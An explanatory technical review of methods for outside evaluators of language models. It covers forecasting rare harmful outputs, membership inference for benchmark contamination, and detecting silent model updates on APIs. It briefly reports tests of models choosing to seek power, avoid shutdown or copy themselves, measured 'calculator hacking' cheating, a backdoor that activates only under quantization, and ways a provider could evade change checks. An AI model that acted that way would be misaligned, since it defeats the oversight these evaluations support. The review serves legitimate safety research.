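The fitted line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they expect of an unbiased method. However, the worst of n prompts exceeds Q(n) about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of them does is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. Even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would therefore be too low for the worst prompt in most deployments, so the fitted line is more conservative than the 34% suggests.

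The method had a larger advantage in forecasting behaviour frequency, with an error of 0.8 orders of magnitude compared with 3.7 for the baseline. These forecasts used the key terms and covered only cases where too few test prompts had crossed the threshold to measure the frequency directly. For aggregate risk over up to 500,000 prompts, the method was off by 1.3 orders of magnitude and the baseline by 2.5.

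Jones and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. In each pair, one action had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasting matters most when no test prompt has raised the probability above 0.5, and in those cases the forecast was off by 0.14 and the baseline by 0.18.

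Most of these researchers worked at Anthropic. Outside evaluators can't repeat the fixed-sentence version through the Anthropic, OpenAI or Google APIs, because none of them offers scoring.

### Repeated sampling as a replacement

Jones and colleagues also tried the method using only sampled text, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key term. If fewer than ten prompts for a substance produced the term at all, they drew 500 answers per prompt. They left out substances for which any of the first 100 prompts produced the term in at least half of its answers, since a developer wouldn't need a forecast for those.

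The highest rates again rose roughly in line with the method's assumption. Forecasts of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts were off by an average of 0.172 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5) according to the paper's main text, though its appendix gives 0.12. Using the highest rate seen in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When the worst rate was below 0.5 in the test but above it in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases.

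These errors are much smaller than those for the fixed sentences, but the sampled rates were far higher, which leaves less room for error in orders of magnitude, and the deployments were smaller. The comparison therefore doesn't show that sampling is more accurate. The experiment does show that text samples can replace log-probabilities when the rates are not too small. With 500 answers per prompt, a prompt with a rate of 0.01 has less than a 1% chance of producing no instances of the behavior, but at a rate of 0.0001 that chance is 95%.

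Sampling still requires many answers. The full check took one million to five million answers for each set of 10,000 prompts, whereas log-probabilities would have taken 10,000 forward passes. Most of those prompts served to verify the forecasts, so an evaluator who only wanted a forecast from 1,000 prompts would need 100,000 to 500,000 answers, or 1,000 forward passes with log-probabilities. The difference in computation is even larger, because each sampled answer takes one forward pass per token.

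Sampling noise can also create a trend where none exists. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a true rate of 0.01 and the evaluator draws 100 answers to each. By luck, the ten highest prompts will typically show four or five harmful answers each. A line through those ten points would predict a rate of about 0.1 for the 1-in-100,000 prompt, ten times too high. Discarding the first batch of answers to those ten prompts and drawing new ones would expose the mistake. Jones and colleagues suggest saving samples by dropping prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten, which would combine well with this redrawing.

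A classifier can rate the severity of each answer, but extrapolating from the highest ratings can produce misleading forecasts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes such a failure with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, on answers from the open-weight model Mistral-Nemo. Detoxify gave a wide range of toxic texts almost the same score, close to its maximum of 1, so the fitted tail reflected the top of the scale instead of the model's behaviour.

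### Where the forecasts go wrong

A fixed sentence captures only one way of causing harm. It leaves out the same instructions in a different order, and a prompt that makes that sentence more likely may not be the prompt most likely to draw out useful instructions. Angell and colleagues criticise these sentences as handcrafted proxies. They instead extrapolate from importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, and these estimates require the model's weights.

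Ten points are also few for extrapolating across two orders of magnitude. In the worked example, changing the elicitation probability of the 1-in-1,000 prompt from 0.0001 to 0.00003 lowers the forecast from 1.7% to 0.27%. Changing it to 0.0003 raises the forecast to 6.1%. A different sample of test prompts can easily make that much difference.

Schwarzer and Niekum separate this noise from errors that depend on the model. The usual way of assigning ranks to the highest scores makes the fitted line too steep on average, so noise tends to raise forecasts. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw few underestimates. The shape of the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If the true curve bends upwards beyond the tested range, the worst prompts will be worse than the line predicts.

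The most worrying error comes from a rare kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain. If one prompt in 10,000 uses an especially effective trick, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of a million will include about 100. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and measuring those scores more precisely wouldn't help, even with access to log-probabilities.

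Real prompts seem to have difficult tails of this kind. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, extrapolating from 250 prompts to only 2,050 gave a probability 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The prompts in the Claude experiments came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

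Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until its tail follows the line. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. Developers can use this method, but outside evaluators can't because they can't retrain the model they are testing.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model. OpenAI has measured part of this effect using only generated text. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these counts with those from real traffic.

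Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 replies per 100,000 and found in 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved. The change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

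This result is reassuring about forecasts of how average rates change from one release to the next, but it doesn't test forecasts of the single worst prompt. It also depends on having recent conversations. Outside evaluators can instead use WildChat, which Williams and colleagues found less accurate but still informative.

### Rare outputs over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a question close to behaviour frequency. They drew random prompts from a precisely defined distribution and asked how often a model that always picks its most likely token outputs one particular token. Their models had only one, two or four layers. They ran more than four billion random prompts to establish the probabilities of these outputs, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too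 few to see most of these outputs even once.

Two of their methods search for prompts that produce the token, using gradients that show how changing each input token would affect the target's logit, and then reweight those prompts by importance sampling. Another method records the model's internal activations just before it computes its logits, splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them. This turns 65,000 real examples into about four billion artificial ones. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap should be zero.

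The search methods were the most accurate, followed by recombining activations. Only the bell-curve method could work with log-probabilities alone, because it needs just the differences between logits, but it barely beat giving the same answer for every token. The more accurate methods need gradients or activations, which in practice means having a copy of the model, so an API that returned every log-probability would not have been enough for them.

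Later work either has the same requirement or addresses a different problem. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, again used one-, two- and four-layer models. They point out that searching through prompts often finds no examples of the rarest events and so gives an estimate of zero. Their method works in stages, like that of Eshra and colleagues, but moves through the space of activations instead of prompts. It was less biased than the older method of recombining activations, which tends to overestimate rare events. But the older method could score better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because of its tendency to overestimate.

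Evaluators can use text-only methods when they control the distribution of prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) filled templates for school mathematics problems with different names and numbers. They learned which values caused errors, sampled those more often and reweighted the results. Each weight depends only on two probabilities of choosing a prompt, both of which the evaluator sets, so the calculation doesn't need the model's log-probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, a single number accounted for 81% of failures, and the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. This reduction depends on failures clustering around particular values and on having a template that covers the prompts of interest.

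Eshra and colleagues also define their own prompt distribution, with the help of a small open-weight model. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to 0.034% of these artificial prompts. That estimate took 3,700 evaluations. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3% and took 1,900. The only models that needed as few as 200 were open-weight models that failed frequently. In tests on open-weight models, using a different model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in deployment.

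## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Safety evaluators can use it to look for benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data. Contamination can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model trained on a published list of harmful requests may refuse everything on the list but still comply with new requests. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) also list privacy audits and detecting copyright violations as uses. An auditor might test for patient records, and a publisher might test for its novels.

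A text in the training data is called a member, and any other text is called a non-member. Most tests compute a score for the text and compare it with a threshold.

### Scores that need log-probabilities

Training raises the probability of the texts a model trains on, so a member should have a higher log-probability than a similar text that the model has never processed. The simplest score is the average loss per token:

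L(x) = −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A text can also have a low loss because it is full of common phrases. To allow for this, the evaluator can subtract the loss of the same text under another model, called the reference model:

reference score = L(x) − L_ref(x)

Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely tokens. It assumes that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very unlikely tokens, while training would have made those tokens more likely in a member. If M is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and |M| is the number of tokens in it, the score is

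Min-K% = −(1/|M|) Σ_{t in M} log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Take the five tokens of "The ferry to Bergen left", with invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability, tested model | −log P | Probability, reference model | −log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| ferry | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| to | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Bergen | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.005 | 5.30 |
| left | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
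| Average | | 3.05 | | 3.60 |

The average loss is 3.05 and the reference score is −0.55. With K at 40, Min-K% averages the values for "ferry" and "Bergen", which gives 5.06. Researchers often set K to 20 on longer texts. Lower values of all three scores suggest that the text was in the training data, but the evaluator needs texts already known to be in or out of that data to set a threshold for each score.

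All three scores require scoring access to the tested model, but the reference model can be any open-weight model. Top-k log-probabilities with prefill are a poor substitute, especially for Min-K%, because the tokens it uses are the most likely to be missing from the top-k list.

### Weak results even with full access

Duan and colleagues tested these scores and two others on Pythia, a family of open-weight models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion, so both groups came from the same sources and period. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

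For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the best score on the Pile as a whole was 0.558. No score exceeded 0.6 on any source except GitHub code, where the best was 0.690. The researchers suggest two explanations. First, developers train on enormous datasets and go through most of the data about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. Second, non-members overlap heavily with members. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members appeared somewhere in the training data.

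Earlier studies had reported AUROCs above 0.7. Duan and colleagues got similar figures by changing only the non-members, as in these results for the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text.

| Score | Non-members from the same period | Non-members with little overlap | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference score | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
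| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |

The members in the last column date from before March 2020. New names and events make later articles less likely under the model, so a test that compares texts from different periods partly measures when they were written. This flaw affects most of the text-only results below. Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so researchers assume that old Wikipedia articles are members and compare them with articles written after the model was trained, which can't be members.

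The scores are also sensitive to small edits. Duan and colleagues replaced random tokens in texts from the training data and applied thresholds that would flag 1%, 5% or 10% of real non-members. Average loss flagged none of the altered texts at any of these thresholds, even when only one token had changed. The test could also miss a benchmark that leaked in a slightly different format.

### Stronger attacks and pooled documents

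Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether better methods would help by using LiRA, one of the strongest attacks. It worked on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Outside evaluators could hardly repeat this on a commercial model, because LiRA requires training many reference models of similar size on similar data.

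Testing many documents together is more promising. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents. They combine paragraph scores into a result for a whole document or collection.

Pooling works because averages are less noisy than single scores. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.55 means the two averages differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. An evaluator who compared 390 suspect texts with 390 known non-members would detect that difference about 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

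Pooling works well for the many benchmarks that have hundreds of questions. But it also magnifies every other difference between the two groups, including date and style. Benchmark designers can prevent this by writing twice as many questions as they need, publishing a random half and keeping the other half secret. If the published half later scores as more familiar, the only likely explanations are chance and training.

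### Estimating the scores from text

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETAL, a method that needs only one generated token for each token of the text. The evaluator gives the model the text before each token and lets it generate the next one. A small language model is then used to measure how similar in meaning the generated token is to the true one. For example, if the text says "We all love" and the model generates "like" after "We all", then "love" was probably fairly likely too. The evaluator converts each similarity into an estimated log-probability and averages the results to estimate the loss.

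The conversion uses a straight line fitted on GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model. The line seems to transfer reasonably well, since its slope varied only from 3.47 to 3.83 across four models. The method takes about 40 calls for a 32-word text, and the evaluator must know how the tested model splits text into tokens.

On WikiMIA, a test set that compares Wikipedia texts about old events with texts about recent ones, PETAL had an AUROC of 0.64 for Pythia-6.9B. The true average loss had the same AUROC, and Min-K% had 0.66. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, PETAL found 4.9% of members and Min-K% found 8.8%. PETAL is therefore a good substitute for the average loss, but the average loss is a weak test when the texts come from the same period.

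Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, look for signs that a model can reproduce a text. They give the model the first half and ask for the rest 50 times, or 100 times for excerpts from books. For each attempt, they calculate what fraction of the true second half is covered by matching runs of words. If the second half has 100 words and an attempt reproduces a run of 20 of them, the coverage is 0.2. They then combine the attempts into one score, for example by taking the highest coverage.

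Their results show how much the choice of non-members matters for commercial models:

| Model | Articles from before 2017 and after March 2024 | Old and new versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The test loses most of its success in the second comparison, which removes most differences in topic. This comparison may be too strict, because a new version of an article can share many sentences with the old one. But a real dispute could depend on telling such similar texts apart, for instance if a publisher wants to know whether a developer used its edition of a text or a similar one from elsewhere.

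The method did better on excerpts from books, with AUROCs of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.91 for three versions of GPT-3.5. The members were famous books that the models had presumably trained on, and the non-members were books published after 2023. Famous books are widely quoted online, so a model could reproduce passages from them without having trained on the books.

### Adding known members and non-members to the prompt

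In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) sample the next word repeatedly at every position, first with the text alone and then with several texts known to be outside the training data (non-members) in front of it. Members tend to lose more of their probability than non-members do when the added texts are unrelated. Yi and Li also created WikiMIA-25, a test set for newer models. Its members are Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016, and its non-members date from March to September 2025.

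They also measured what log-probabilities add on a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini. Their method had an AUROC of 0.853 with text alone, 0.870 with the model's token boundaries added, and 0.937 with the log-probabilities of generated tokens added as well. The gap in dates probably inflates all three figures, but the comparison suggests that an evaluator gains a good deal from log-probabilities even without scoring access.

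*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* builds on this approach. It estimates the average log-probability of the text's words in three contexts: alone, after seven known members and after seven known non-members. With A standing for these averages, the score is

score = (A after non-members − A after members) / A alone

All three averages are negative, so a higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. On commercial models, the researchers drew ten samples for each word in each context. Testing 240 texts of 32 words took about 237,000 requests per model, or nearly 1,000 per text. Each text cost about a dollar to test on GPT-5-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, and about a third of a dollar on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hidden reasoning would add to the cost on models that always reason.

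On average across these three models, the method found 42.0% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The texts came from WikiMIA-25, so the members were about nine years older than the non-members.

The added texts may make this problem worse. In tests on Pythia-6.9B with the original WikiMIA, the estimated log-probability of the text alone had an AUROC of only 0.59, and adding both contexts raised it to 0.85. But the known members in the prompt were old articles and the known non-members were recent ones. An old article might become more likely after other old articles because it resembles them, whether or not the model had trained on it. When the researchers used correctly labelled GitHub texts in the prompt instead, the AUROC fell to 0.57. This fits the resemblance explanation, though it could also mean that the method needs examples from the same field as the text being tested.

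Results for this kind of test can also be hard to reproduce. Yi and Li reported that their method found 51.3% of members on Claude Haiku 4.5 at a 5% false-alarm rate. When the word-level method's developers reran Yi and Li's method on the same benchmark, it found 6.2%, hardly better than chance.

Evaluators with full access can do much better with the same idea. On WikiMIA-25, using the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the word-level method had an AUROC of 0.659. ReCaLL, which compares a text's true log-probability with and without a prefix of texts known not to be in the training data, had an AUROC of 0.910.

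### Asking about people and organisations

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model has trained on information about a person or an organisation, not on a particular text. They give the model a name and a list of related clues, such as places and other names, and ask who or what the name refers to. They repeat the question after changing the clues, such as by reordering them or by removing or replacing some. If the answers agree, the model has probably seen the name in training. They use a classifier trained on known cases to make the decision.

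The test takes at most 25 calls per name. Its AUROC reached 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organisations on OpenLLaMA-7B, whose training data is known. It reached 0.94 for people on Qwen2.5-72B.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Zhu and Yang made up the non-members by joining halves of two real names, then took each clue from a different Wikipedia page. Some of Qwen's responses described the list as looking like a random assortment of names and dates, so the test may detect clues that don't belong together. A fairer test would use real people who are absent from the training data, and true clues about them.

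Even a reliable version would answer only some of auditors' questions. It could help someone find out whether a model had learned about them, but it couldn't show that a developer had trained the model on a particular book or benchmark.

### How much a positive result proves

How likely a positive result is to be correct depends on what share of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 texts, of which 100 were in the training data. At the word-level method's average rates, the test flags 42 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so about 48% of positive results are correct. The next table gives the same calculation for each model.

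| Model | Members found at 5% false alarms | Chance that a positive result is right, if 10% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.1% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 67.3% | 60% |
| Average | 42.0% | 48% |

A negative result provides even less evidence. At the average rates, 58 of the 913 texts that the test doesn't flag are members, so a negative result lowers the probability of membership only from 10% to 6.4%.

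The false-alarm rate is uncertain. The researchers set aside seven non-members for the prompts, leaving 113, so the 5% threshold depends on about five texts. If the true rate were 10%, a positive result would be right only 32% of the time.

The rates would probably be worse for texts from the same period. Suppose the test separated members from non-members only as well as N-gram coverage separated old and new versions of the same articles for GPT-4, with an AUROC of 0.57. If the scores again followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would find about 8% of members. A positive result would be right about 15% of the time, little better than the 10% the auditor started with.

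A positive score for a single document is weak evidence that it was in the training data. It might justify asking a developer for records, but it shouldn't decide a copyright case or support a public claim that a benchmark leaked. A long passage reproduced word for word is much stronger evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. It still doesn't show where the developer got the passage, and models don't reproduce most of their training texts this way. For a benchmark, the best evidence from scores comes from comparing the pooled scores of its published questions with those of questions chosen at random from the same set and kept secret.

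### Marker texts and training records

Authors can make future tests far more reliable by planting a marker in a text before they publish it. For example, a benchmark's designers could generate 1,000 random strings of digits, put one in the published file and keep the other 999 secret. The test is positive if the published string has the highest log-probability. If that string was not in the training data, this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, because each string is equally likely to rank first. With this false-alarm rate and the same 42% detection rate, a positive result would be right about 98% of the time if 10% of the texts tested were in the training data.

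This test needs scoring access, but not a reference model or other texts of known membership. With text-only access, the evaluator can give the model the first half of the marker and see whether it writes the rest. The chance of guessing ten random digits is one in ten billion, so a correct completion would be almost conclusive. A failure would be only weak evidence that the text was absent, because a model may not memorise a string that appears only once in its training data. Markers also can't help with texts already published, and a developer might remove the marker but keep the questions.

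An auditor with access to the training data could settle most cases without these scores by searching it for the text. The developer could also run the search on the auditor's behalf. The search would have to catch reformatted and paraphrased copies, perhaps by looking for documents that share many seven-word sequences with the benchmark. It would also have to cover data used after pretraining, including text written by other models, which may themselves have been trained on the benchmark.

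Partial access would also help. The paper on the word-level method suggests that in an authorised audit, the developer could supply known members from its training data or from planted markers, and the auditor could write new private documents as non-members. The auditor could then measure the false-alarm rate on the actual model, provided the two groups match in date and style.

Finding a benchmark in the training data doesn't show that it raised the model's score. To measure that effect, an evaluator can compare the model's scores on the published questions and on unpublished questions of the same difficulty. This requires only the model's text output.

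## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

A safety test measures the model that answered on the day of the test. The provider can later retrain that model, compress it, change the instructions it is given or send some requests to a different model, all without changing the name. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model's name stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

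Routine changes can undo safety training. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can noticeably increase unsafe behaviour, according to *Q-realign* (2026). To save money, many providers also quantize models, which means storing their weights with fewer bits. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), quantizing to 3 bits per weight introduced bias on 6% to 21% of the test items that had previously shown none, and the damage did not show up in standard quality measures. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) mentions an attack that makes a model behave well at full precision but maliciously once quantized.

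Providers' documents aren't enough to establish which model is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and found that none let an outsider confirm that the served model was the one in its published safety evaluation. DeepSeek used the identifier "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's older API returns a code that is supposed to identify the system behind each answer, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that the code changed too often to help. They sent identical requests to six model names over two months and collected 69,600 codes. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. Many of these may reflect hardware or software changes that hardly affect the answers.

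An outside evaluator therefore has to check the model directly. Repeating a full safety evaluation every day would cost too much, but a cheaper check can show when a repeat is needed.

### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Chauvin and colleagues developed log-probability tracking for this purpose. The evaluator sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output with its top-k log-probabilities, and repeats this ten times. On a later date the evaluator sends ten more identical requests. For each of the m tokens that appear in any of the lists, let aᵢ be its average log-probability in the first batch and bᵢ its average in the second. The test statistic is the average gap:

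S = (1/m) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

In the example of the Greek sun, suppose an update changes the probability of B from 0.844 to 0.81, of A from 0.114 to 0.15, and of C from 0.042 to 0.04. The log-probabilities change by 0.041, 0.273 and 0.049, so S is 0.12. Detecting the same shift reliably by counting sampled answers would take more than 1,000 runs on each date.

S is never exactly zero, even if the model hasn't changed, because batching and hardware make log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that log-probabilities for the same model differ between types of chip and between software packages.

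A permutation test allows for this noise. The evaluator pools the 20 responses, shuffles them into two random groups of ten, recalculates S and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the split by date is equivalent to a random split, so its S should be typical of the shuffled values. If it has changed, the split by date separates old responses from new ones, which makes S larger than in most shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the original. Because the shuffled groups contain the same noise as the original groups, the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how large the noise is. A provider that moves an unchanged model to new hardware may still trigger the test, and Chauvin and colleagues count that as a change worth disclosing.

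The test's sensitivity was measured on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, or the removal of about one weight in 1,000. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. In one of the models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

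### Changes on live APIs

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

None of the providers confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed.

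The survey was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical listed token became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the survey would have missed the shift in the example above. The survey detected no changes at OpenAI, which rules out large changes to the first token's probabilities but does not rule out small updates.

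Frequent testing needs a strict rule for raising an alarm, because an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by adding up evidence over successive checks, using only text.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that compares two batches of answers to the same prompts. The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their tokens match. If answers from the same batch resemble each other more than answers from different batches do, the two batches probably came from different distributions. One batch serves as the reference and can come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same API on an earlier date, so the test also works on closed models.

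With 25 prompts and about ten 50-token answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. One provider's Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

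Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same test. It detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For a larger model, when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to tell quantized models' answers from the originals', and these were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

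Providers can also change their output for innocent reasons, such as adopting a new default temperature. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a text-only audit that flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change 8% of the time.

An evaluator who has a copy of the advertised model can calculate log-probabilities locally when the API doesn't return them. *API-TAIL* (2026) collects 200 answers from an API, scores them with the local copy and fits one temperature to the whole batch, which corrects for most differences that aren't caused by a substituted model. It then counts the answers that are still far less likely under the local copy than the copy's own answers usually are. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-positive rate was at most 6.9%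 on 26 endpoints with no substitution.

The researchers gave two older methods the same allowance for legitimate differences: model equality testing and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Neither ever detected a 10% substitution in short answers. With default settings, API-TAIL never detected a 10% share of answers from the previous Qwen release on the developer's own platform. It also treats 8-bit serving as legitimate, so it can't help an evaluator who wants to detect that kind of compression.

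### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that makes text almost as informative as log-probabilities by using prompts for which two tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token.

Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so that each appears half the time, and a small update raises one logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises only to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. Sampling at temperature 0.001 divides the logits by 0.001, so the gap between them becomes 10 and the token's share rises to 99.995%, which a handful of samples is enough to reveal.

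Rounding makes some logits exactly equal, though such ties should otherwise almost never occur, and noise between identical requests can change which token ranks first in a near-tie. To find prompts where the top token varies, the evaluator sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The evaluator then collects 50 reference answers for each of five prompts. Each later check collects three answers per prompt and compares their shares with the reference. A prompt with two equally likely answers gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, but five such prompts all do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

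The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 73% to 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model.

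The next table compares the main checks. AUROC here is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. The multiple-choice test uses 100 algebra questions, each repeated ten times.

| Check | Access needed | Requests per check | Detection | Cost of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Top-k log-probabilities | 10, one token each | AUROC 0.915 on small changes | $0.16 |
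| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | 15, one token each | AUROC 0.90 on small changes | $0.25 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 250, up to 50 tokens each | AUROC 0.670 on small changes; 77% of quantized or watermarked models | $170 |
| Multiple-choice test | Text | 1,000, five tokens each | AUROC 0.878 on small changes | $380 |
| API-TAIL | Text and a copy of the model | 200, up to 30 or 400 tokens each | At least 69% of 10% substitutions in 13 of 16 settings | Under $160 |

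The first four costs use the same GPT-4.1 prices and leave out the reference batch. They are calculated from the published yearly figures, which are not directly comparable because they assume different request rates. The $0.14 a year that Chauvin and colleagues give for log-probability tracking covers one request an hour, so a fresh batch of ten takes ten hours to collect. The $2.20 a year for B3IT covers all 15 requests every hour.

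B3IT's AUROC is also hard to compare with the others because it comes from nine models and includes smaller changes. In the same experiments, model equality testing did better at temperature zero, with an AUROC of 0.88 at about $7.60 per 1,000 checks. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the multiple-choice test overlap, so the two clearly differ only in cost.

### How a provider could defeat the check

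A provider that recognises the prompt "x" as a test could send it to the old model or return stored log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues argue that storing values for every possible prompt would take too much memory, and that customers would punish a provider caught cheating. An evaluator can make cheating harder by collecting reference log-probabilities for many ordinary-looking prompts on the day of the safety test, then using each prompt only once afterwards. The evaluator could also compare the returned log-probabilities with how often each token appears in the model's output, which would expose some false values.

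Sending only some requests to another model also weakens the check. If a tenth of requests go to a substitute, a batch of ten will contain no substituted answers 35% of the time. A batch of 29 would contain at least one 95% of the time, but averaging across the batch would dilute its effect, so the evaluator should also look for individual outliers.

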